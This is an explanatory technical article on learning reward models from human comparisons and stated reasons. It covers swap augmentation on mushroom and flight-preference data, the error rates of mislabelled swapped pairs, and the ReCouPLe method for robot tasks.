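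The first, broader reading produces far more data. Suppose mushrooms have six features with three possible values each, and the forager mentions only one feature. Each of the other five can take any of nine combinations of values across the two mushrooms, so the broader reading gives 9⁵, or 59,049, pairs including the original, compared with at most 32 under the narrower reading. For a continuous feature like price, the broader reading puts no natural limit on the number of pairs.

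Choosing prices freely also goes further beyond what the person said. The traveller accepted a $200 difference in price to avoid a stop. Swapping the prices keeps that difference at $200, but choosing them freely could produce a comparison in which she supposedly prefers a $4,000 nonstop flight to a $200 flight with one stop. Peng and colleagues chose "irrelevant here" because it is more cautious, and left a comparison of the two readings to future work.

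Even if the system takes silence about price to mean only that price was unimportant on this trip, a linear reward model cannot limit that conclusion to this trip, because it has just one weight for price. Swaps from this trip push the weight towards zero for every trip, and the system has to rely on other comparisons to push it back.

To keep the two readings apart, a model must let the importance of a feature change with the situation. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) describes one way to train such a model. People see two situations and pick the one in which a specific feature is better respected, or answer that the two are equivalent. They can also specify that a feature doesn't depend on context, which saves them from answering questions about it. The "equivalent" answer would also be useful in Peng and colleagues' feature-level questions, because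 it lets people express indifference.

### Foragers with perfect answers

Peng and colleagues first tested their method with simulated foragers, who answered every question according to a known reward function. The mushrooms had six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell) with three values each, such as stinky, pleasant or neutral for smell. The researchers made six reward functions, two each with one, three and six relevant features, and drew the functions' weights from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

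The researchers compared four kinds of training data. The baseline had only comparisons between whole mushrooms. A second version added comparisons on each feature, a third added swap augmentation instead, and the full method used both. The simulated foragers also supplied the list of relevant features, so their descriptions were always complete and correct. The researchers scored each reward model by the probability it gave to the option that was best under the true reward function.

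The full method learned an accurate reward function from fewer examples than any other method, and the baseline did worst. Each part helped on its own, especially with few examples. Peng and colleagues say that removing either part made the results only slightly worse, so one part alone seems to provide most of the benefit.

The advantage was largest when few features mattered, as the counting argument predicts. If each feature's three values are equally common, two random mushrooms differ on a given feature two-thirds of the time.

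| Relevant features | Unmentioned features | Most new pairs from one comparison | Average new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 31 | about 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | about 3.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, a forager who correctly lists all six features leaves nothing to swap, so swap augmentation should have no effect. But Peng and colleagues report that both parts contributed meaningfully for all three kinds of reward function, and they don't explain how swaps could have helped in the third. Perhaps a reward function meant to have six relevant features gave one of them a weight of zero, but this is a guess.

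The researchers expect real preferences to resemble the upper rows because they believe people usually care about only a few features. This is plausible for mushrooms but less obvious for flights.

"Fewer examples" here means fewer pairs, and a forager in the full method gives seven answers and a description for each pair, compared with one answer in the baseline. Counting examples is the right measure if showing people a new pair takes a lot of time or effort and asking extra questions about it takes little. A fairer test of the questions would give the baseline seven times as many pairs and check which method learned more.

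### From a sentence to a list of ones and zeros

In the mushroom simulation, the system received a correct feature mask directly, but people write sentences, which have to be turned into masks. For their second experiment, Peng and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to convert descriptions that customers had typed in FlightPref. They sampled 20 reward functions along with the descriptions written for them. GPT-4 received each description and the full list of eight features, and returned a mask with a one or a zero for each feature.

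One customer wrote, "american or delta prefered. more stops good, but long length of stops bad". A reasonable mask would be:

| Feature | Mask |
|---|---|
| Arrival time before meeting | 0 |
| American | 1 |
| Delta | 1 |
| JetBlue | 0 |
| Southwest | 0 |
| Longest stop | 1 |
| Number of stops | 1 |
| Price | 0 |

The zeros for JetBlue and Southwest are debatable. A customer who prefers American or Delta is presumably less keen on the other two, so an equally sensible reader might mark all four airlines as relevant, which would affect the swaps the system makes. Treating each airline as a separate feature also causes a practical problem. Applied literally, the algorithm can swap the JetBlue entry without the Delta entry and create a flight that belongs to both airlines or to neither. A linear reward model can score such a flight even though no customer could book it.

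The mask also omits part of what the customer wrote. From "More stops good", a reader learns that stops matter to this customer and that, unusually, the customer wants more of them. The mask records only that stops matter, so the reward model has to learn the direction of the preference from the comparisons, even though the customer stated it. Lin and colleagues' model could use the direction of a preference as well as its topic, but it was more complex.

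The full method again learned an accurate reward function from fewer examples than the baseline. However, only the sentences came from people. The researchers calculated the preference labels from the known reward functions and turned each choice among three flights into two comparisons. The full method had simulated answers about every feature as well as GPT-4's masks, so its lead over the baseline does not measure how much the sentences contributed.

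Peng and colleagues did little to optimise their prompt and did not report how often GPT-4's masks were correct. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how accurate such masks are. In that study, GPT-4o read instructions for a robot arm that hands over a coffee mug. Nineteen numbers described the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of a person, a laptop and a table. For an instruction like "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o had to mark the numbers that mattered.

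The researchers measured precision, the share of marked numbers that were truly relevant, and recall, the share of relevant numbers that GPT-4o marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Ambiguous, such as "Stay away" | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by a language model | 71% | 88% |

With clear instructions, GPT-4o identified every relevant feature, but about a fifth of the features it marked as relevant were not. These false positives reduce the number of extra pairs that swap augmentation can produce. Missing a relevant feature is worse, because the system then swaps something the person cares about, so recall matters more than precision. Recall fell when the instructions became vague.

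To clarify a vague instruction, the researchers gave GPT-5 a person's demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration curves away from the table, "Stay away" probably means "stay away from the table". GPT-5 found the intended meaning 76% of the time across six preferences. Clarification greatly improved precision but, if anything, slightly lowered recall. A system that learns from comparisons could similarly check which features differ between the two options before it interprets a vague reason.

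How a system applies a mask also affects how much an error in the mask hurts performance. One version of the robot's reward model set every number marked irrelevant to zero. Another kept all the numbers but was penalized if its reward changed when random noise altered one marked irrelevant. Both did well with perfect masks. With GPT-4o's masks, the zeroing version performed poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the penalized version still did better than a model without masks. Swap augmentation is closer to the second approach because it leaves every feature in the model, so a wrongly masked feature can still get some weight if enough real comparisons support it.

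*PREDILECT* (2024) also uses a pretrained language model to interpret what people write about their preferences, here for training robots. The language model highlights what mattered in a comparison, and the researchers change the reward model's training objective to account for those highlights. In all three projects, the designer can let people write freely without collecting a new set of annotated sentences for each task, but still has to decide in advance what the language model may pick out.

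### Thirty-six people and their mushrooms

Peng and colleagues also ran a study in which people provided the comparisons themselves. They recruited 36 participants on Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, and divided them into three groups of 12. The first group compared whole mushrooms, the second also compared each feature, and the third did both and wrote descriptions. Every participant answered 30 queries, five for each of the six reward functions from the simulation.

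The participants learned to read a reward function, used it to calculate how tasty each mushroom was and answered accordingly. Like FlightPref's customers, they didn't use their own tastes. People supplied the labels and descriptions, including any mistakes, but the researchers set the preferences, so the learned reward functions could be checked against the true ones. Participants could also see which features had weight, which made it easier to write a complete description.

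Reward models trained on the third group's answers did best, and their advantage was again greatest when few features mattered. This is evidence that ordinary people can supply both kinds of extra information accurately enough for training, at least when the correct reasons are on the screen.

The study also tested whether the extra questions were a burden. The researchers timed participants and had them rate their experience on a seven-point scale, then used t-tests to compare each richer format with plain comparisons. Each p-value below is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the format had no effect.

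| Compared with plain comparisons | Feature questions | Feature questions and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Harder to describe preferences | Yes (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.43) |
| More frustrating | Yes (p = 0.01) | No significant difference (p = 0.19) |
| Took longer | Yes (p = 0.03) | No significant difference (p = 0.41) |

Peng and colleagues conclude that descriptions do not significantly increase effort, and that describing the important features is more natural than giving feedback on all of them. The second conclusion is believable, but the results are strange if the third group answered every question the second group did, because adding a description to the same work should not make the task quicker. Perhaps the descriptions made the feature questions easier to answer. It is also quite possible, with 12 people per group, that the third group happened to contain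 faster and more patient people.

The small groups are an even bigger problem for the first conclusion. Suppose descriptions raised frustration by half a standard deviation, conventionally a medium effect. A one-tailed t-test with 12 people in each group would detect it only about a third of the time, and would miss even an effect twice as large about a quarter of the time. So although the study detected no added effort, it cannot establish that the extra questions required none.

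In a workshop version of their paper, Peng and colleagues wrote that participants felt "equally able" to communicate their preferences accurately. The conference version reports no significant difference, which is all the test supports.

Peng and colleagues also report 11 degrees of freedom throughout, but a standard t-test on two separate groups of 12 has 22. This number depends on the sample size and affects the p-value. Eleven would be right for a paired test, in which the same 12 people tried both formats, but here different people tried each one. It may be a slip in the write-up. One printed result, p = 0.08 for a t-value of −1.81, fits a two-tailed test with 22 degrees of freedom, although the researchers describe their tests as one-tailed. The error probably doesn't change the overall picture, but it is another reason not to rely on the findings about effort.

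### What the method needs from its features

Every part of the method depends on a list of features that the designer can separate from one another. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences can't be broken down this way, such as simply preferring a football to a basketball. The feature-level loss needs a separate reward for each feature, so it has no obvious way to represent such a preference. Combinations of features pose a similar problem. A traveller might accept a long layover in Paris but hate one in Newark, so neither "longer" nor "shorter" would be the right answer to a question about layovers alone.

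A second caveat is that the system has to connect a person's words to the right features, which is known as grounding. "I want an easy trip" might refer to stops, layover length, arrival time or all three. Flight data at least has labelled columns, but a robot with a camera has to connect "the big one" to something in an image, and it may have no variable for size.

The experiments also involved only single choices, with no later decisions that depended on them. The researchers chose this setting to avoid the complications of long-term planning. In a robot's movements, features are often physically linked. If one movement is fast and brief and another is slow and long, swapping only their speeds would describe two movements that cover different distances. The edited features may not correspond to anything the robot could do.

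Hwang and colleagues, who studied the red and blue boxes, object that Peng and colleagues' method assumes structured features designed for the task, so they adapted the feature-level loss to robot tasks without such features. Their version uses a language model to convert the stated reason into a vector, then trains the reward model to score the preferred movement higher in that vector's direction. It does not include swaps. Within each training task, each colour always appeared with the same size, and the researchers reversed the colours for the test.

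| Task after the colours were reversed | Comparisons only | With the adapted feature loss |
|---|---|---|
| Picking, from numerical data | 60% | 62% |
| Placing, from numerical data | 82% | 80% |
| Picking, from camera images | 17% | 29% |
| Pushing, from camera images | 67% | 81% |

These are the shares of comparisons that the reward models predicted correctly when each learned two tasks together. The extra loss helped with images and made almost no difference otherwise. When picking from images, both models did worse than chance, so they were still relying on colour most of the time. A competing group adapted the method for this test, so the results shouldn't count as a verdict on the original. They do suggest why swaps matter. Teaching a model that size is important doesn't teach it to ignore colour, and when the two always coincide, the model can satisfy both losses by using colour.

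Swapping a single feature between two options is even harder when the options are text. Peng and colleagues give the example of swapping the toxicity of two language model outputs. A flight's price is a single value in a table, but swapping toxicity means rewriting both outputs, which may also change their length, tone and accuracy. The original label then applies to a pair that differs in ways the person never considered.

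*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite answers, producing pairs that differ mainly in one chosen attribute. Because these edits may accidentally change other things, the researchers add a second kind of pair. They take two answers to one question, attach them to an unrelated question and label the result a tie. If a reward model has learned to favour bullet points, these ties teach it that bullet points should not raise the score of an off-topic answer. This removes some accidental preferences without requiring anyone to isolate bullet points in the text. The ties don't show how the model should score bullet points in a relevant answer, where a reader may have a real preference about them.

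## When the extra comparisons are wrong

Swap augmentation assumes that people don't care about features they don't mention. Suppose a traveller says she chose a flight because it was cheap, but doesn't mention that she also cares about the number of stops. Swapping the two flights' stops and keeping her label may then produce a mislabelled comparison, a training pair whose label contradicts the person's true reward function. Peng and colleagues don't work out when this happens. The condition and error rates below were derived for this reference and assume a linear reward function, as Peng and colleagues do.

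### When a label survives a swap

Let D be the reward of the preferred option minus the reward of the rejected one. D is positive if the person chose the option that was better for them. With a linear reward function, D is the sum over all features of the feature's weight times the difference between the two options on that feature. Let D_S be the part of this sum that comes from the swapped features.

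Swapping reverses the sign of those contributions and leaves the others, which add up to D − D_S, unchanged. The new difference is

(D − D_S) − D_S = D − 2D_S

The label is still right only if D_S is less than half of D. If the system swaps every unmentioned feature at once, this means the mentioned features must have contributed more to the choice than the unmentioned ones did.

For example, a reward function might measure price in thousands of dollars and count each stop as 0.5. A traveller with a weight of −1 on both features would pay up to $500 to avoid a stop. Flight A is cheaper than flight B and has fewer stops, so she books flight A. She explains that she chose "the cheap one".

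| Flight | Price | Stops | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| A after swapping stops | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| B after swapping stops | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

Stops contributed 0.5 of the 0.8 in D, more than half, so after the swap she would prefer B, which has one fewer stop and costs $300 more. The label still marks A as preferred. If she had said "the nonstop one", the system would have swapped the prices instead, and the label would have been right because price contributed only 0.3.

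A swap can distort the reward model even when its label is right. If the traveller's weight on price were −2 instead, then after the swap price would favour A by 0.6 and stops would favour B by 0.5, so she would still prefer A, but only by 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model she would pick A about 52% of the time, compared with 75% for the original pair, yet the system records the same label for both. If it trains a linear model on these two pairs alone, the best weight on stops is zero, whatever the weight on price, because the pairs are identical except that the stops have changed places. The number of wrong labels therefore understates how much the swaps can hide a real preference.

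### How often swaps go wrong

Call the total contribution of the mentioned features M and that of the unmentioned ones U. Suppose that, from one pair of options to the next, M and U vary independently and follow normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations s_M and s_U. The person's original choice depends on the sign of M + U. After a swap of all the unmentioned features, the correct choice depends on the sign of M − U. The two signs differ exactly when U is larger than M in absolute size, and the probability of that is

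error rate = (2/π) × arctan(s_U / s_M)

When the two spreads are equal, half the labels are wrong, which is no better than chance. The error rate is about 30% when s_M is twice s_U and 16% when it is four times s_U. To bring the error rate down to 10%, s_M must be more than six times s_U.

In Peng and colleagues' mushroom simulation, the descriptions listed every relevant feature, so s_U was zero and every swapped label was right. Swapped labels are much more likely to be wrong in FlightPref, where an average of 6.4 of the eight random weights are non-zero, so customers often care about features they don't mention. On average, 3.2 weights are at full strength (1 or −1), 3.2 are at half strength and 1.6 are zero.

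The next table applies the formula to this average customer, assuming that flights vary equally on every feature. Under that assumption, a full-strength feature accounts for four times as much variance as a half-strength one.

| What the customer mentions | Variance from mentioned features | Variance from unmentioned features | Error rate when all unmentioned features are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
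| One full-strength feature | 1 | 3 | 67% |
| Two full-strength features | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Three full-strength features | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| All 3.2 full-strength features | 3.2 | 0.8 | 30% |
| 3.2 non-zero features picked at random | 2 | 2 | 50% |

These figures are rough, partly because airlines are yes-or-no features that don't vary independently. FlightPref includes the true weights, so counting the mislabelled comparisons directly would be easy, but Peng and colleagues don't report a count. Their full method still beat plain comparisons on this data, perhaps because its simulated answers about individual features made up for some bad swaps.

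The formula also assumes that what a person mentions doesn't depend on the pair they are comparing. A speaker who looks at both options and names the feature with the largest contribution produces far fewer wrong labels. If only two features matter, the larger contribution always outweighs the smaller one, so the swapped label is never wrong. Naming one of two equally weighted features at random gives an error rate of 50%. With three equally weighted features, the error rate is 61% for a speaker who names one at random. It is 18% for a speaker who names the one with the largest contribution, because the other two can together outweigh it.

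A reason given for a specific choice is therefore safer to use than a general description. Someone who says "I dislike stops" may be telling the truth but have chosen a particular trip only for its price. An extra comparison made by swapping the prices would then be wrong.

### Misread sentences and lost directions

The parser, which turns a sentence into a feature mask, can also add errors. If the traveller says "cheap and nonstop" and the parser misses "nonstop", the system creates the same mislabelled comparison as if she hadn't mentioned stops. If the parser marks a feature she didn't mention, the system doesn't create a wrong label, but it can make only half as many pairs if the options differ on that feature.

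The more features a description mentions, the more likely a parser is to miss at least one. In the mug-handover study, GPT-4o marked 91% of the relevant numbers when instructions were vague. If a parser caught each feature independently with that probability, it would record all three features in a description 75% of the time. But the numbers in that study were coordinates and rotations, so the rate for flights could be quite different.

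Hwang and colleagues also measured the effect of mask errors on a real robot arm. They compared models by regret, the difference in reward between the best available movement and the one the robot chose. Compared with a model that received the instruction but no mask, regret was 59.4% lower with perfect masks and 44.8% lower with GPT-4o's masks, so the imperfect masks kept about three-quarters of the benefit. The training method probably limited the damage, because it discouraged the reward model from using masked features but didn't prevent it from doing so.

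Even a perfect mask leaves out the direction of a preference, so the system can't check whether a traveller's reason fits her choice. Suppose she says "I like low prices" but books a $500 nonstop flight instead of a $200 flight with two stops. Price counted against her choice, so the stops must have decided it. The system keeps the prices, swaps the stops, and records that she prefers a $500 flight with two stops to a $200 nonstop flight. With a weight of −1 on each feature, she would prefer the $200 nonstop flight by 1.3, so the error is much bigger than the one in the first example.

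Swapping all the unmentioned features produces a wrong label whenever the mentioned features, taken together, counted against the chosen option. A parser that recorded whether each mentioned feature counted for or against the choice could catch many of these cases, and the system could skip the swap for those pairs. Basu and colleagues mention a related variant of their model, in which a person is likely to name a feature only if it favors the option they chose.

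### Flights that cannot exist

Swapping FlightPref's four airline entries separately between two flights can leave a flight with two airlines or none. For example, if a traveller prefers a JetBlue flight to a Delta flight and doesn't mention either airline, swapping only the JetBlue entry leaves the first flight with no airline and the second with two.

| Airline entries swapped | Airline of preferred flight | Airline of rejected flight |
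|---|---|---|
| Neither | JetBlue | Delta |
| Both | Delta | JetBlue |
| JetBlue only | None | JetBlue and Delta |
| Delta only | JetBlue and Delta | None |

Half the combinations are impossible, whatever else the system swaps. They can also produce wrong labels even when exchanging the airlines properly would be harmless. Suppose the traveller likes JetBlue and Delta equally, with a weight of +1 on each, and chose the JetBlue flight because its lower price made its reward 0.3 higher. Exchanging the airlines leaves the difference at 0.3. Swapping only the JetBlue entry changes it to 0.3 − 2 = −1.7, but the system still records that she prefers the flight with no airline to the flight with two airlines she likes.

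The obvious fix is to treat the airline as a single feature with four values, so that all its entries change together. Peng and colleagues' printed algorithm doesn't do this, though their released code may handle airlines separately. An expanded version in their appendix uses one index for a feature of the first option and another for a feature of the second. The two indices are presumably meant to match, but the pseudocode doesn't require it, so a programmer who followed it literally could copy one flight's price into the other's number of stops.

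Grouping the airlines would still leave some impossible flights. FlightPref has one feature for the number of stops and another for the length of the longest stop. Swapping only the first can create a nonstop flight with a four-hour stop.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Most research on label noise in reward learning concerns language models. The human comparisons used to train them already contain many doubtful labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model disagreed with 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers, and with 20% of those in TL;DR, a similar dataset about summaries. Reversing those labels before training produced better language models on both datasets, which suggests that the reversals corrected more errors than they introduced.

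Reward models can tolerate a fair amount of random noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that making half the training labels arbitrary lowered a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 84.3% to 75.7%. When all the labels were arbitrary, accuracy fell to 53.2%, close to chance.

Accuracy can stay high while the reward model gets worse. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models of two sizes on HH-RLHF with between 0% and 50% of the labels reversed. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers had halved once 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. With half the labels reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking one at random. The reward model's scores for the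 chosen answers still rose as it considered more candidates, so the answers would have seemed to improve steadily to a developer who watched only those scores.

It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in reward nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Swap errors are more common in close pairs when the mentioned features dominate. If s_M is twice s_U, the label on a nearly tied swapped pair is wrong about half the time, compared with 7% for a pair whose true difference is two standard deviations. Wu's result suggests that these errors could be especially harmful, but it comes from neural networks that judge chatbot answers and may not apply to a linear model with eight weights.

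Swap errors are also systematic, which is perhaps a bigger concern. In a linear model, random label flips tend to shrink all the weights by a similar proportion, which has little effect on how the model ranks flights. Swaps instead shrink the weights of the features the person leaves out. If a traveller always mentions price and never mentions stops, collecting more of her reasons will increase the model's confidence that stops don't matter to her, rather than average the error away.

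### Fewer swaps, smaller weights and more doubt

One remedy is to swap fewer features at a time. For the average FlightPref customer who mentions all their full-strength features, swapping one half-strength feature gives a wrong label about 16% of the time, compared with 30% for swapping every unmentioned feature. Swapping a feature they don't care about never gives a wrong label.

Swapping is meant to remove accidental correlations between unmentioned features and the person's choice, but the cautious approach of swapping one feature at a time would leave them mostly intact. If two flights differ on five unmentioned features, it gives five new pairs instead of 31. Each feature keeps its original arrangement in five of the six pairs, counting the real one.

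Another option is to keep all the pairs but give the synthetic ones less influence:

total loss = loss on real comparisons + λ × loss on synthetic comparisons

Peng and colleagues' algorithm adds the new pairs to the dataset with the same weight as the original ones, which amounts to λ = 1. In the earlier example, a traveller took a nonstop JetBlue flight "because it has no stops", and her reason generated three extra comparisons. The table shows how λ affects the probability that she simply hates stops, if the four possible reward functions start at 25% each.

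| λ | Probability that she simply hates stops |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 1/3 | 57% |
| 1/2 | 72% |
| 1 | 95% |

With λ = 1/3, her one remark counts as one observation instead of three. With λ = 1/2, the result happens to match the 72% from Basu and colleagues' model of how people choose which feature to name. No single value of λ will suit everyone, since some people describe their preferences far more completely than others.

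A system could also correct for errors if it knew how common they were. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for labels that are wrong with a known probability ε:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the label reversed) / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.5, the labels contain no information and the denominator is zero. The guide suggests that most human annotation noise falls between 5% and 20%, well below the rates estimated above for FlightPref. The correction also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, which isn't true of swaps. It isn't true of human errors either, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), since annotators disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates a separate probability of error for each comparison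 from its content.

A system that makes its own comparisons should be able to do something similar more easily, because it knows which features it swapped. It could use its current weights to estimate D − 2D_S and discard any pair for which the estimate is negative or close to zero. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found higher regret in simulations with more ambiguous labels, which supports this kind of filtering in general. But the estimate depends on the weights the system is trying to learn. Early in training, a model that wrongly gives stops a weight of zero would keep every pair made by swapping stops.

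The more thorough solution is to stay uncertain about the features a person leaves out. Lin and colleagues' model keeps a range of possible values for all eight weights, so the weight on stops can stay uncertain after a remark about price, until later choices provide evidence. Basu and colleagues' model similarly treats a named feature as evidence whose strength depends on how likely the person was to name it. In the first flight example, stops contributed 0.5 and price 0.3. With the noise level set to 1, their formula gives the traveller a 45% chance of naming price even though stops mattered more, so her answer is only weak evidence that she doesn't care about stops.

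Basu and colleagues' model also handles careless answers better than swap augmentation does. If people named features at random and the model's noise setting reflected this, it would learn only from their choices, whereas swap augmentation would still produce comparisons from every stated reason. People can also answer "I don't know" when asked for a reason, and the model then uses only their choice. Basu and colleagues assume that people give this answer when the features contributed about equally, which is also when the comparison produced by a swap is likely to be close. The drawback is that the designer needs a realistic model of how people choose their words, while swap augmentation works with ordinary reward-model training.

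In doubtful cases, the system could show the traveller a swapped pair and ask whether she would still take the $200 flight if it had a stop and the $500 flight didn't. If she said no, her answer would correct the wrong label and show that avoiding a stop is worth more than $300 to her.

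## Learning from reasons without a fixed list of features

Swap augmentation needs a separate column for each property. A robot that learns from camera images has no such columns, and no sensor measures whether a movement was careful. Several groups of roboticists have therefore tried to connect people's words to a description of behaviour that a neural network learns. Most of their systems still contain a short list, usually of the topics the words can be about.

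### A reason as a direction

The adapted feature loss that failed to stop a robot from relying on colour was a baseline that Hwang and colleagues built to test their own method, ReCouPLe ("Reason-based Confusion Mitigation in Preference Learning"). ReCouPLe learns from comparisons between trajectories, which are records of a robot's states and actions over time. A comparison can come with a sentence such as "the cube is larger".

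The system converts three things into vectors, or lists of numbers, of the same length:

- φ represents a trajectory and comes from a neural network that training adjusts.
- θ represents the task description, such as "pick up larger cube to target sphere".
- ψ represents the stated reason.

The vectors θ and ψ come from T5, a language model that stays fixed throughout. The reward of a trajectory is the dot product φ · θ, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.

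ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

aligned part = ((φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)) × ψ

orthogonal part = φ − aligned part

The dot product of each part with θ gives an aligned reward and an orthogonal reward, which add up to the total reward.

Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show how the split works. Let ψ = (1, 1) represent the reason "the cube is larger" and θ = (2, 0) represent the task. Suppose the network represents handling the large cube as (2, 2) and handling the small one as (1, 1), and adds (2, −2) if the cube is red. Handling a large red cube is then (2, 2) + (2, −2) = (4, 0). Its dot product with ψ is 4, and ψ · ψ is 2, so the aligned part is 4/2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2). The orthogonal part is the remainder, (2, −2).

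| Cube picked up | φ | Aligned part | Orthogonal part | Aligned reward | Orthogonal reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | (4, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, −2) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Small blue | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Large blue | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Small red | (3, −1) | (1, 1) | (2, −2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |

If the training data contain only large red and small blue cubes, this network appears excellent because it scores the large red cube 8 and the small blue cube 2. But size accounts for only 2 points of that 6-point gap, and color accounts for the other 4. The network therefore scores a small red cube above a large blue one, by 6 to 4, which is the causal confusion that the reason is supposed to prevent.

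### Three losses

ReCouPLe trains the network with three losses. The reason loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the aligned rewards alone. In the example, the aligned rewards differ by 2, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of 88%, compared with 99.8% if it could also use colour. To lower this loss, the network has to make trajectories differ more along the direction of the reason.

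The consistency loss discourages the network from explaining the choice in any other way. It has two versions. ReCouPLe-EC, for "equality constraint", penalises any difference between the two orthogonal rewards:

(orthogonal reward of A − orthogonal reward of B)²

For the large red and small blue cubes, this is (4 − 0)² = 16. The network can reduce it to zero by no longer adding reward for red. The large cube then has a reward of 4 and the small one 2, whatever their colours.

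ReCouPLe-IC, for "inequality constraint", is more lenient. It encourages the aligned gap to be larger than the orthogonal gap, by maximising

exp(aligned gap) / (exp(aligned gap) + exp(orthogonal gap))

Here that is e² / (e² + e⁴), or about 0.12, so the network is heavily penalised. This version also keeps the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the total reward.

The inequality loss is equivalent to swap augmentation. Exchanging the orthogonal parts of the first two trajectories in the table gives (2, 2) and (3, −1), which are the large blue and small red cubes in the bottom rows. The Bradley-Terry probability that the large blue cube wins is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁶), which is again 0.12. The two formulas always agree because swapping the orthogonal parts reverses the sign of the orthogonal gap and leaves the aligned gap unchanged. ReCouPLe-IC therefore adds the comparison that was missing from the robot's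 data without anyone first having to identify colour as a feature.

Finally, the ratio loss applies when the aligned reward makes up more than a set share of the total. Without it, the network could put the whole reward in the direction of the reason and lose everything else about the task. This limit leaves room for rewards that both trajectories earn. If the robot got 4 points for gripping either cube, the total reward would be 8 for the large cube and 6 for the small one. The orthogonal rewards would still be equal, and the aligned reward would make up half of the total or less.

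People's reasons are needed only during training. Afterwards, the robot scores a new trajectory from φ and the task description.

These formulas don't guarantee that the direction of "the cube is larger" will represent size. If large cubes were always red, the network could represent redness in that direction and satisfy all three losses. ReCouPLe guards against this by learning several tasks together. Suppose the large cube is red in a picking task and blue in a placing task. The same sentence explains the choices in both, so a network that represented redness in the sentence's direction would fit one task and fail the other. A model that learns both tasks from comparisons alone can still fit them by rewarding red in one and blue in the other, because each task has its own θ.

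The method also depends on how T5 represents the two sentences. The aligned reward equals (φ · ψ) × (ψ · θ) / (ψ · ψ), and training can't change ψ · θ. If the vectors for the reason and the task were at right angles, the aligned reward would be zero for every trajectory and the robot could learn nothing from the reason.

### Reversing the colours

Hwang and colleagues gave ReCouPLe the same colour-reversal test as the adapted feature loss. A robot in the ManiSkill simulator has to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In the training data, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling and always blue for pushing and placing. Every task had 1,000 comparisons, all with the reason "the cube is larger". The table shows how often each reward model ranked a pair correctly after the reversal.

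| Task after the colours were reversed | Comparisons only, one task | Comparisons only, all tasks | ReCouPLe-EC | ReCouPLe-IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained on two tasks* | | | | |
| Picking | 54.0% | 60.0% | 82.0% | 63.3% |
| Placing | 83.0% | 82.0% | 94.0% | 80.7% |
| *Trained on four tasks* | | | | |
| Picking | 54.0% | 70.7% | 77.3% | 60.0% |
| Pushing | 98.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Placing | 83.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 80.7% |
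| Pulling | 86.7% | 90.7% | 86.0% | 86.7% |

With the original colours, every model in the table scored above 95%. After the reversal, ReCouPLe-EC reached 82.0% on picking, compared with 54.0% for a model that learned picking from comparisons alone. Some of that gain came from learning two tasks together, which raised the comparisons-only model to 60.0%.

ReCouPLe was not always the most accurate method. On pulling, ReCouPLe-EC was less accurate than the comparisons-only model that learned all four tasks, and the adapted feature loss did best, with 91.3%. Training on four tasks instead of two also lowered ReCouPLe-EC's accuracy on picking and placing, although more tasks should have made colour a less useful shortcut. With two tasks, ReCouPLe-IC barely improved on learning from comparisons alone, and with four it did worse. Hwang and colleagues explain that the strict version suits this data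 because size decides every comparison and little else varies. That is reasonable, but the inequality loss directly trains the model to rank swapped pairs correctly. The swapped vectors probably did not match those the network produced for real scenes with the colours reversed.

Most of the improvement came from the consistency loss. When the researchers removed it, average accuracy after the reversal fell from 87.2% to 72.6% with two tasks, about the same as with comparisons alone. Removing the ratio loss as well made no further difference with two tasks and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points with four. The stated reason therefore helped mainly by limiting what else the model could use.

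The researchers also trained robots on the learned rewards. In scenes with the colours reversed, robots trained with ReCouPLe succeeded more often than robots trained with the other reward-learning methods, especially at picking and pulling. ReCouPLe's reward models were no more accurate than the others on pulling, so accuracy again did not fully predict the robots' success. In a separate set of tasks, though, accuracy and success rates correlated at 0.92.

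ReCouPLe's advantage was larger with camera images. On picking, where the comparisons-only model had ranked 17% of the reversed pairs correctly, ReCouPLe-IC scored 43.3% and ReCouPLe-EC 70.7% after training on two tasks. After training on four tasks, both versions of ReCouPLe scored at least 96% on every task, while the comparisons-only model scored between 53.3% and 86.7%.

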